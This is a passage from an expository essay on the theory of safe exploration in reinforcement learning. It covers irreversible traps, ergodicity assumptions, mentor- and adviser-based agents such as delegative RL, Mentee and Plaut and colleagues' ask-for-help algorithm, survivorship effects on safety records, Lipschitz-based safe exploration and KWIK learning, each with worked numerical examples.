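Nobody would deliberately choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter say it should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. A universal prior depends on the programming language used to measure how simple an environment is. One possible test is whether programs from a standard language become only slightly longer when translated into the chosen language. But with the weights above, translating them into a language that produces the dogmatic prior adds only seven bits. Translating in the other direction also requires a description of the dogma, which is short if the dogma is simple. The theorem therefore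 shows that a prior can seem natural by this test and still paralyse an agent, though it doesn't show that most priors do.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, but an agent that explores enough to rule out every imagined trap will also enter the real ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected gap between V\* and V goes to 0 under this method in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. But Cohen and colleagues show that this method, among others, will get an agent destroyed or incapacitated. Leike and Hutter had already noticed the problem in BayesExp, a similar agent, which has to take exploratory actions that, by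 its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent. The best-known such assumption is that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can reach any state from any other. Another is that someone resets the environment at regular intervals.

Either assumption makes the Heaven or Hell problem easy. Suppose hell lasts only 100 pulls, after which the agent is back at the two levers. The agent can pull b once to learn what it does. At worst, it misses 100 rewards of 0.5, or 50 in total, and it never needs to test b again. That is a regret of 0.05 per pull over 1,000 pulls, and 0.00005 over a million. The calculation is the same if someone resets the machine every 100 pulls.

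Assuming ergodicity also rules out imagined traps. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its prior contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and its planning horizon grows without limit. No environment in its prior has a permanent hell, so the agent can't hold a dogmatic belief that exploring would lead to one.

Strict ergodicity is a stronger condition than necessary. As Cohen and colleagues observed in their paper on Inq, a long conversation never returns to the same state, but that doesn't mean that any remark is fatal. Leike and colleagues instead use a condition called recoverability, which roughly means that whatever the agent has done, its prospects must eventually become as good as if it had acted optimally from the start. With this condition and some minor ones on discounting, they prove that regret under Thompson sampling grows more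 slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to 0. They describe recoverability as unavoidable for a result of this kind.

These guarantees weaken as mistakes take longer to undo. For Markov decision processes, Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound on worst-case regret that grows with √(DSAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps and D the diameter, which is the expected time to get between the two states furthest apart. With 10 states, 2 actions and a million steps, and ignoring a constant factor, the bound is about 14,000 when D is 10 and about 141,000 when D is 1,000. An agent that runs for only a short time has good reason to treat a slow recovery much like a trap.

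Kosoy also notes that in some versions of episodic learning, only the scoring resets. The environment never returns to its starting state, and each episode's regret is measured from wherever the agent has ended up, which again hides any trap it has entered. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind, in broad enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

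An agent can be reset after every crash in a game or a good simulator, but a spacecraft or a patient in surgery cannot be reset. Kosoy points out that a simulation may leave out the details that matter. Plaut and colleagues expect that sufficiently general agents will meet situations in the real world that their training never covered.

Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption of ergodicity with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that is wrong about the noise often does only slightly worse than expected, but one that is wrong about ergodicity can fail catastrophically, because the assumption leads it to ignore the mistakes that matter most. The agent can't always safely check the assumption for itself. In Heaven or Hell, it has to pull b to find out whether it can come back from b.

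### What the proofs leave open

The destruction theorem applies to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment. These include an environment in which a switch does nothing the first seven times it is pressed and opens heaven on the eighth, a possibility no engineer would design a robot around. An agent that can rule out such environments has no need to keep pressing, and the theorem does not apply to it, although the agent might rule out the wrong environments.

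The theorem also gives no timescale. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and each exploration has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. The agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, but it has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million steps, and its chance of survival falls to one half only after about 10³⁰ steps. Cohen and colleagues warn that such a simple schedule doesn't explore enough to learn every computable environment, so an agent that met the full standard could be destroyed much sooner. How much sooner depends on the agent and its environment.

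NP-hardness likewise describes the worst cases. For example, Heaven or Hell contains a trap, but finding its Bayes-optimal policy takes a single comparison between h and 0.5.

Heaven or Hell also depends on the two worlds looking exactly alike until it is too late. If lever b had a label that was right 90 per cent of the time in either world, an agent that followed the label would cut its long-run regret from 0.25 per pull to 0.05 in both. A mentor who knew what b does could reduce it to 0.

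## Proofs that learning can be safe with help or enough caution

In the Heaven or Hell problem, a mentor can protect an agent only if the agent asks before it pulls the lever. An agent that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor, but it never learns to act alone. Theorists therefore try to limit both how much the agent loses and how often it asks.

### An adviser who avoids traps

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act itself or let an adviser choose the action. The adviser's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and its result. The agent starts with a finite list of equally likely hypotheses. Each describes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and how the adviser behaves in it.

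The adviser has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that enters a trap. It must also, in every state, take an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than some small ε. A sane adviser can still get very little reward. If ten levers are all harmless and only one gives a reward, an adviser that pulls levers at random is sane, but an agent that always delegates to it gets only a tenth of the available reward.

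The algorithm is posterior sampling with a safety check.

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws one hypothesis and adopts the best long-run policy for it.
2. Before each action, it consults every hypothesis it still holds. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take that action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs on the result and, if it delegated, on what the adviser chose.
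4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold. If that includes the one it drew, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check, and delegates when there are none.

On the two-lever machine, the agent needs to delegate only once. Suppose it draws the hypothesis that a is the good lever. It delegates because the adviser would never pull a under the other hypothesis. The adviser pulls a, which refutes the other hypothesis, and the agent pulls a from then on. Because a sane adviser never enters a trap, the agent can judge whether the adviser might pull a lever instead of judging directly whether the lever is dangerous.

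Delegations are rare because each one is informative. The agent delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so the adviser's choice helps show which hypothesis is right. Since the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, it has only a finite amount to learn.

Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many rounds ahead the agent cares about. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and that, with high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than about H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the bounds for H = 10,000 are a regret of 0.1 per round and 10 delegations. For H = 100 million, they are 0.01 per round and 100 delegations.

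The worst-case regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses N, as N^1.5, which is a factor of 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Because regret per round can't exceed 1, this factor alone makes the bound uninformative until H passes about 10¹². The bound depends much less on the adviser's skill. It rises only about tenfold if the adviser's chance of acting optimally drops from one in 10 to one in 100,000.

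The agent also takes a small risk when it discards an unlikely hypothesis, which may be true. With 10 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, its chance of ever discarding the true one is at most 0.9 per cent. Its designers have to set the threshold in advance for a particular value of γ. They also have to ensure that the true environment and adviser are on the list, since the proof covers no others.

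### Asking in proportion to what there is to learn

Finite lists of environments are a severe restriction. Cohen and colleagues, who proved that agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal end up destroyed or incapacitated, also designed Mentee, an agent for all computable environments that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee starts with a prior over environments that includes the true one, and a prior over mentor policies that includes the one the mentor is following.

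At each step, Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor acted for the next step, the next two steps, the next three, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. The one-step estimate can contribute at most 1/2 to the probability of deferring, the two-step estimate 1/6, the three-step estimate 1/12, and so on, with these limits adding up to 1. Mentee also counts its estimates from the last few steps, so that when learning something takes three steps, it has a reasonable chance of deferring for all three. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs.

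An agent expects to learn less from each new observation as it gains experience. In a simple case with two levers that give rewards at unknown rates, the amount it expects to learn from one more pull of a lever is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pulls of that lever it has already seen. It therefore expects to learn about a hundredth as much from another pull of a lever it has seen pulled 1,000 times as from one it has seen pulled 10 times.

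Cohen and colleagues prove that, as long as Mentee doesn't become more and more farsighted, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0 and the value of its policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's. If Mentee kept deferring with some fixed probability, it would keep expecting to learn and would gain infinite information over an endless life, which is impossible because its priors contain only finite uncertainty. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would notice if its own policy earned less. It may also do better than the mentor, as it did in a simulation.

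Neither theorem gives a timescale, and neither guarantees that Mentee is safe. Suppose Mentee faces Heaven or Hell, where lever a gives a safe reward of 0.5, and its prior gives a 90 per cent chance that lever b leads to heaven. The mentor knows that b leads to hell and always pulls a. Whenever Mentee doesn't defer to the mentor, it expects 0.9 from b and 0.5 from a, so it pulls b. Its performance then matches the mentor's exactly, because the theorem compares the two from Mentee's current position, and the mentor could earn nothing in hell either. Cohen and colleagues claim that Mentee's exploration is safe, but admit that Mentee may still destroy itself while doing what it thinks best.

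Part of the trouble is that Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. It can watch the mentor avoid lever b a thousand times without suspecting that something is wrong with b. Kosoy's agent would suspect b, because each of its hypotheses links the adviser's behaviour to the environment. If the adviser would pull b at least one time in ten in heaven, then the agent's probability of being in heaven would fall from 90 per cent to less than one in 4,000 after 100 delegations in which the adviser pulls a.

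### Judging by the worst plausible model

The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020 avoids Mentee's mistake in another way. It judges each action by the worst outcome predicted by any model it still finds plausible, instead of averaging over all its models. If even its best option looks bad by that test, it defers to a mentor.

If the agent still finds hell plausible, it values lever b at 0, however likely heaven is, so it pulls a and collects 0.5. On the two-lever machine, where either lever may break everything, both levers are worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent asks the mentor. Once the mentor's choices make one of the models implausible, the agent can act alone.

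The agent's behaviour then depends on how improbable a model must be before the agent ignores it. If it ignores models with a probability below 1 per cent, a hell with a probability of 2 per cent stops it, but one of half a per cent doesn't. If it ignores almost nothing, it will nearly always find some model in which its best option is terrible, and it will keep asking for help. Pessimism also can't protect the agent from a trap that appears in none of its models.

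Plaut and colleagues group this agent with earlier work that is mainly about safety. They note that where such work does guarantee reward, the guarantee measures the agent's performance only from the states it has reached, as with Mentee. They also object that Bayesian methods are hard to compute in complex environments.

### Surviving every round

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a prior over environments. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. It never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster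 happened but not how likely it was.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. Each of these is the product of the chances of surviving each round, so small risks add up over many rounds, as they did for the robot that kept pressing the switch. This regret has to approach 0 as T grows, which is much stricter than the requirement in most learning theory that only the average regret per round approach 0.

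An agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds cannot, in general, learn safely. Plaut and colleagues prove that there are cases where the mentor is certain to survive and such an agent is almost certain not to. For example, suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the range is divided into 20,000 equal sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other causes a catastrophe one time in 80,000 on average. The mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other, so the agent has to guess in at least 19,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes the risky action about 475,000 times, and its chance of surviving is below 1 per cent.

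The mentor's policy in this example has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes for a far obstacle but not for a near one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are reasonably spread out. If an adversary can pick each input exactly, the proof requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

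They also assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, if the agent is in state s and takes the action the mentor chose in state s′ instead of the mentor's action for s, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between s and s′, for some constant L. A later paper by the same group gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the second spot like the first lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a good measure of distance has to put the two spots far apart, even though they are almost the same size.

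The agent combines a default learner with a rule for unfamiliar situations. The default learner keeps a weight on each policy the mentor might be following and uses the weights to propose an action. Suppose the agent controls a car and the default learner proposes driving on. The agent then searches the examples it stored from earlier unfamiliar situations for the most similar one in which the mentor drove on. If that example is close enough to the current situation, the car drives on. If not, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the example. The agent also asks in a small random share of rounds, so that the default learner can lower the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor.

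The default learner limits the number of mistakes, and the rule for unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each. In the later paper's version, with one-dimensional inputs, a simple class of policies and L = 1, an agent makes roughly 330 mistakes in a million rounds, ignoring constants. Each mistake adds at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, so the total risk is at most about 33 per cent. Over 10¹² rounds the agent makes about 20,000 mistakes, but it requires much closer matches to familiar situations, so each mistake adds at most a one-in-a-million chance and the total is at most about 2 per cent.

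All of these results measure the agent against its mentor. A mentor who survives each round with probability 0.999 will almost certainly not survive 10,000 rounds, and an agent that does equally badly has no regret. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

### From survival to reward

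An agent can survive without doing anything useful. *Avoiding Catastrophe* left open whether an agent could also earn nearly as much as its mentor in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. The later paper, by Plaut and colleagues, proves that the same algorithm can do this. The result holds even for infinite state spaces, where the agent may never see the same state twice.

The proof has three steps, each of which uses a guarantee for one kind of learner to prove a guarantee for another. The first step starts with an ordinary learner, which is told the right answer after every round. If a learner instead asks at random, k times on average in T rounds, its regret is at most T/k times an ordinary learner's regret over k rounds. The second step adds the rule for unfamiliar situations to get an agent that avoids catastrophe. The third step shows that any agent with such a guarantee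 also earns high reward.

That last step works because the agent never sees its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the guarantee holds at once for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones invented afterwards. If the agent tended to end up in worse states than the mentor would, a critic could define "avoiding catastrophe" so that the agent's choices scored badly, which would contradict the guarantee. The agent's total reward regret is at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret. If catastrophe regret shrinks like T^(−1/4), reward regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), and its average per step goes to 0.

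Unlike Mentee's theorem, this one counts the damage from traps, because it compares the agent with the mentor from the start.

### The price of many dimensions

If n numbers describe a state, both regret and the number of times the agent asks for help grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. For n = 1 the exponent is 3/4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent then asks about 32,000 times in a million steps, or 3 per cent of the time. For n = 10 the exponent is 21/22, and it asks about 534,000 times, or 53 per cent of the time. The share falls to 1 per cent after 10⁸ steps for n = 1 and after 10⁴⁴ for n = 10.

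The agent has to cover the space of possible situations with examples. If the examples are a tenth of a unit apart, the agent needs about 10 questions to cover a line of length 1 and about 10¹⁰ to cover a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length. The algorithm therefore accepts looser matches in higher dimensions. In a run of a million steps, it treats a state as familiar within a distance of 0.001 from a known example when the number of dimensions, n, is 1, and within 0.28 when n is 10.

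Traps don't seem to be the reason this is so slow, since Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko got the same exponent in 2012 for infinite environments where every error is recoverable. An agent can also reduce risk somewhat by asking more questions. For n = 1, the algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe* asks about T^(5/6) times instead of T^(3/4), but its regret for catastrophe shrinks faster, as T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/4). Examples collected beforehand would probably help more, since they could cover much of the space before the agent starts.

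Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Part of it takes too long to compute, and the algorithm has to observe its state fully. It also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has such a detector.

### Learning safely without a helper

A helper can also make the agent's surroundings safer instead of answering its questions. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents keeping a child's environment nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the parents stop, the child should know which things are too dangerous to investigate.

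An agent without a helper can still learn safely if it knows of a harmless way to study the danger. For example, the two-lever machine could have a third lever, c, which gives no reward but lights a lamp that shows which lever is bad. The agent's prior still contains a trap, but the agent can pull c once and then pull the good lever forever. Its regret is 1 however long it plays, so the prior is learnable.

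The lamp doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, independently on each pull, then after 31 pulls of c the chance that most of the readings are wrong is below one in a million, so the agent's expected regret over a million pulls is less than 32. But if the lamp is wired wrongly in one machine in ten and gives the same reading on every pull, repeating the test adds no information, and the agent keeps a 10 per cent chance of ruin.

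The agent also has to know beforehand that c is harmless. If its prior gives a 1 per cent chance that pulling c breaks the machine, using c brings back a risk that study can't remove. To study safely, the agent must start with some knowledge it doesn't have to test, supplied by its designers or its earlier experience.

Even when a safe way to study exists, the agent may not find it, because computing the best policy for a prior with traps is NP-hard. Kosoy has sketched a "metacognitive" agent to address this. The agent has a prior that may be unlearnable, but it can compute what that prior predicts after any history. It treats these predictions as a program it can run and study, and looks for simple descriptions of the program's behavior. One such description might be a short list of rules for telling which actions are safe, with a claim that following the rules never causes a long-term loss.

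This agent learns in two ways. It first learns which description fits by running simulations of its own beliefs, which it can explore freely because a simulated disaster does no harm. It then learns how to act within the chosen description by ordinary trial and error. In the simplest version, the agent finishes all its simulations before the trial and error begins. In a more realistic version, it keeps looking for new descriptions as its beliefs change, so it takes easy opportunities to learn about the world when they arise.

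This is a sketch, not a theorem about a finished algorithm. It could help an agent that already has the knowledge it needs but can't work out what follows from it. It can't help with Heaven or Hell, because simulating a prior that gives the two worlds even odds will only return even odds. A trap that the prior gives no weight won't appear in any simulation.

### What each approach assumes

| Approach | Environments | What the helper must do | What the agent achieves | What can still go wrong |
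|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | A finite list of finite MDPs | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Average regret against the best policy goes to 0 | The truth is not on the list, or the agent discards it |
| Mentee | All computable environments | Explore without causing the harm in question | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor from wherever it is | It enters a trap while acting alone |
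| Pessimistic agent | Those its models describe | Act acceptably when asked | Avoids options that look bad in any plausible model | Its set of plausible models leaves out the real danger |
| Asking when a state is unfamiliar, for survival | Infinitely many inputs, with local generalization | Follow a learnable policy that is almost always safe | The total extra risk of catastrophe goes to 0 | It judges two situations similar when they are not |
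| The same, for reward | MDPs with infinitely many states, with local generalization | Follow a learnable policy | Average regret against the mentor goes to 0 | The same, and it asks very often in high dimensions |
| Safe study without a helper | Those where harmless tests reveal the traps | No helper | Average regret goes to 0 | The test is itself a trap |

Only delegative reinforcement learning and safe study guarantee results close to the best possible. The methods of Plaut and colleagues guarantee results close to the mentor's, which is a lower standard if the mentor is mediocre, but they cover far more than a finite list of environments.

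### Whether the mentor assumes the problem away

A sceptic can object that the hard part of learning safely is finding out where the traps are, and that a mentor who never enters one must already know where they are. The proofs would then show only that an agent can copy someone who has solved the problem.

Plaut and colleagues concede that their method can fail in Heaven or Hell. No agent can succeed there without some further assumption, so they assume that a mentor is available, which they argue is often true in practice. A surgeon can supervise an AI surgeon and a backup driver can take over a car, but nobody can promise that a car will never crash irreparably. Because a mentor may not always be available, they would also like to study cautious learning without one.

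Kosoy argues that an agent unavoidably needs prior knowledge, and that this knowledge already exists for any task a person can do. Getting it into the agent is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Delegation transfers the knowledge without anyone having to write it down.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that a mentor can avoid a trap without knowing it is there, which I think matters more than either of these points. In a complex environment, some dangerous sequences of actions are so long and odd that no mentor would carry them out, even though he couldn't recognise them as dangerous if he saw them. A pilot, for example, can be a good mentor for flying without having thought about most of the ways to crash a plane. For the same reason, Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who acts to one who vetoes the agent's proposals, unless the mentor can reliably spot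 a risky action as it comes up.

This reply works as long as the agent stays in situations the mentor is used to. If the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and delegates to a mentor who knows nothing about reactors, the mentor's ordinary habits no longer keep him out of traps. Even a competent mentor may act badly if he takes over partway through a plan and can't tell what the earlier steps were for.

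Kosoy accepts that this is a problem and suggests that the adviser keep a diary of his reasoning. An agent learning from him would have to keep the diary too. The adviser wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so neither would the agent. This might work, but Kosoy presented it as an idea that still needed formal analysis.

An earlier essay on the same approach, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, assumes much less about the adviser than a previous version, which required the best action to be the adviser's most likely choice. The essay requires only that the adviser avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. It calls even this condition unrealistic for humans, and unsuitable for modelling the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, because the condition assumes an adviser who can already avoid every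 catastrophe without help.

The sceptic is right that these agents don't discover traps that nobody could have avoided. They are still useful because they can start with a helper who is safe but slow, expensive or unskilled, and need that helper less and less. In Kosoy's case, the agent also ends up acting nearly optimally.

### When the answer itself does the harm

All these proofs concern exploration traps. They show how to protect an agent that might do damage by trying things, but they assume that asking a mentor for help does no harm beyond taking up the mentor's time. In an information trap, the mentor's answer could harm the agent.

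The models build in the assumption that asking for help is harmless. In Kosoy's model, delegating has exactly the same effect on the world as taking the adviser's action directly, so nobody can punish the agent for having asked. In the reward version by Plaut and colleagues, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their survival version lets an adversary choose later inputs in response to the agent's questions. But its regret compares the mentor and the agent on the same inputs, so it doesn't count the harm if asking leads to harder inputs.

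Measuring regret against a mentor can completely hide an information trap. In the counterfactual mugging, a mentor who sees heads may sensibly refuse to hand over $100. Before the toss, an agent that has learned to do the same can expect nothing from the stranger, while a policy of paying would be worth $450 on average. Its regret is still zero because the mentor would have got nothing either. Similarly, in Chicken, an agent known to consult a cautious mentor gives the other driver a reason to keep going straight.

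The model in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* comes closest of these to including an information trap. It has "corrupt" states, in which both the adviser and the reward signal become unreliable, as might happen if someone had deceived or threatened the adviser. The essay proves a regret bound while requiring the adviser to be sane only in uncorrupted states. This covers some cases like that of Ulysses, in which the agent's sources of guidance stop being trustworthy. But the agent enters a corrupt state through its own actions or the adviser's, and receiving advice still has no effect of its own.

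Small information hazards wouldn't undermine the bounds. Suppose each answer reduces the agent's reward once, by at most one unit. In the one-dimensional case, the agent asks about 32,000 times in a million steps, so it loses at most about 0.03 units per step on average, and this average keeps falling as it asks less often. But if an answer can do lasting damage, a single one is enough to undermine the bounds. Asking would then be another untried action, and an agent that asked a second mentor whether to take it would face the same doubt about the second mentor's answer.

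## Whether past observations can reveal a trap before the agent enters it

An agent without a trustworthy mentor can still learn from its own history. If it has taken 1,000 steps without lasting harm, it can try to infer how safe the next 1,000 will be.

### How much a safe record shows

Suppose each step has the same unknown probability r of springing a trap, and the agent starts out thinking every value of r from 0 to 1 equally likely. It survives n steps with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of r. In the same way, it survives n + N steps with an average probability of 1/(n + N + 1). An agent that has already survived n steps therefore survives N more with probability

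(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

After 1,000 safe steps, this gives the agent a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the next step, but only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000. After a million safe steps, its chance of surviving the next million is also about 50 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of surviving 1,000 more steps, it would need about 99,000 safe steps first.

The formula is a version of Laplace's rule of succession, and it depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a second agent starts with a probability of one half that there are no traps, and spreads the other half evenly over the possible values of r. After the same 1,000 safe steps, its chance of surviving another 1,000 is 99.95 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is 99.9 per cent. Both agents reasoned correctly from the same observations, which don't show which agent started with the better prior.

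The record also covers only what the agent has done. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent learns nothing about lever b from a thousand safe pulls of lever a.

The assumption of a constant risk fails when someone can choose when to strike. A swindler might borrow $10 a thousand times and repay every loan so that the lender will trust him with $5,000, which he then keeps. An honest borrower would also have repaid all thousand loans, so the repayments don't help her tell the two apart. If she initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that he was such a swindler, she should still think so, whereas the formula puts the risk on the next loan at about one in a thousand. Requiring more repayments doesn't help if the swindler knows how many she requires, because he can make that many before he strikes.

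A long record does help if faking it would cost more than the swindler could gain. Suppose each repaid loan costs the swindler $1 in interest and the lender never lends more than $500 at once. Then he can't profit from building a record of more than 500 repayments. But to use this argument, the lender has to know how much he could gain and how much each repaid loan costs him, and she can't learn either from the repayments.

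### Records that only survivors keep

Any agent that can read its own record has avoided every fatal trap so far, however dangerous its surroundings. Suppose 1,000 agents each run a 1 per cent risk of destruction at every step. After 500 steps, about seven are left, all with perfect records. The formula gives each of them an 83 per cent chance of surviving another 100 steps, but the true chance is 37 per cent. The survivors have applied the formula correctly, and it is right on average over the worlds that its prior describes, but in this world it makes all of them overconfident.

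Records from other agents can mislead even more, because agents that die don't report what happened to them. Suppose 1,000 climbers take a northern route on which half of them die, and another 1,000 take a southern route on which 1 per cent die. A newcomer who interviews all the survivors will talk to 500 people from the northern route and 990 from the southern one. To compare the death rates, she also has to know how many people set out on each route.

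However, survivors can count their narrow escapes. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that close calls may sometimes be detectable. Suppose a rope stops ten falls for every fall that kills. A climber whose rope has stopped 20 falls in 1,000 climbs then faces a risk of a fatal fall of about one in 500 per climb, and her chance of surviving another 1,000 climbs is about 14 per cent. The formula, using only her record of survival, would have put that chance at 50 per cent.

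An agent can also learn from recordings of what happened to others. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and co-authors (2021) in which the agent checks whether one state always comes before another in the recordings. If it does, the agent infers that it can't get back from the later state to the earlier one. In kitchen videos, for example, whole eggs always come before broken ones. The agent can learn that breaking an egg is irreversible without breaking one itself, but only if the videos show someone else doing so. The method has a theoretical basis but no guarantee about regret. It also can't tell the agent which irreversible changes are bad, and some are necessary, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

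### Inferring safety from measurements nearby

If danger changes gradually, an agent can use a measurement in one place to judge places it hasn't visited. For example, a skater who measures 20 centimetres of ice doesn't expect open water half a metre away. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm based on this idea. Every state has a safety score, which the agent can measure only roughly and which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent knows that the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the score at one state is at least l, then the score at a state d units away is at least l − Ld, so the agent can treat that second state as safe if l − Ld is at least h.

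For example, suppose a robot moves in steps of one metre and its score must not fall below 0. The score is 4.5 where the robot starts and drops by 1 with every metre, so it is 0.5 at four metres and −0.5 at five. The robot doesn't know this, but its instrument reads 4.5 and is accurate to within 0.5, so the robot knows that the score is at least 4. If it uses L = 2, it can conclude that the next two positions are safe, since 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. At two metres it finds that the score is at least 2, which makes three metres safe. At three metres it can only establish that the score is at least 1. Since 1 − 2 is negative, it stops there, although four metres would also have been safe.

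A robot with L = 1 would have identified all four safe positions, and no others, from its first measurement. A robot with L = 0.5 would have concluded that everything up to eight metres was safe and walked into danger at five metres. Setting L too low is worse than setting it too high, because it can lead the agent into a trap rather than just keep it out of some safe positions.

A place can also be safe to stand in but impossible to leave. The algorithm therefore adds a state to its safe set only if the agent can reach it from states already in the set and can return to them through states it has shown to be safe. The agent then visits the state whose score it is least sure of among those that might help enlarge the set, measures that score and repeats the process.

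Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability its designers can choose, their agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores essentially every state that any method starting from the same place could show to be safe. The agent has to begin somewhere it knows to be safe, and it has to know exactly where each action leads, how smooth the score is, and the value of L. A mentor can replace some of this knowledge, so the agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe* doesn't have to know L.

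Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation using maps of the Martian surface. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and included a crater that the simulated rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm limited it to 25. In 525 rounds it explored more than 80 per cent of the ground it could safely reach, and it stayed out of the crater. With a version of the algorithm that avoided steep slopes but didn't check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. Another version checked for a way back but ignored slopes, so it treated every location as one the rover could return from. The rover crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe climb.

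This tested the method more than the theorem, because the researchers tuned the terrain model to get good results at the map's resolution and used much narrower margins of error than the proof requires. With an accepted 5 per cent risk of failure, the theorem's formula requires margins of more than 300 standard deviations after 100 measurements, but the rover used no more than two.

The method fails at a sharp edge. Suppose the score stays at 4.5 up to three metres and then drops to −10 at a cliff. A robot with L = 1 stands at three metres, reads 4.5, concludes that it can safely go as far as seven and falls off. For this ground L would have to be at least 14.5. The robot could then infer from a reading of 4.5 only that the next 28 centimetres are safe, so a robot that moves a metre at a time would never set off. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee safe exploration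 without some prior knowledge of how safety varies, and give a discontinuous score as an example.

A different measure of distance might put the two sides of the cliff far apart, as it could with the X-ray spots, but whoever chooses the measure has to know something about where cliffs are. This kind of inference suits ice and hillsides, which mostly change gradually. It suits contracts much less well, because one added clause can ruin the person who signs.

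### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

An agent may not need to know how danger varies if it can recognise the limits of its own knowledge. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a strict standard for this, called KWIK learning. The learner must either answer each question accurately to within some margin or say "I don't know", in which case it finds out the truth. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit. It can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. All this must hold even if an adversary picks the questions.

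One of their examples is a bar where one regular is an instigator and another is a peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. The learner has to predict fights without being told who is who. With three regulars, Dora, Eli and Fay, there are six ways to assign the two roles. Suppose Dora and Eli come in on the first night. Some assignments imply a fight and others don't, so the learner answers "I don't know" and then sees a fight. Fay must therefore be the peacemaker. When Eli and Fay come in on the second night, the learner correctly predicts no fight, even though it has never seen this group before.

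With ten regulars, the learner has to answer "I don't know" at most 89 times, because it gives that answer only when the hypotheses it still holds disagree. A learner that memorised each group separately might have to give it 1,024 times, because it would do so for every group it had not seen before.

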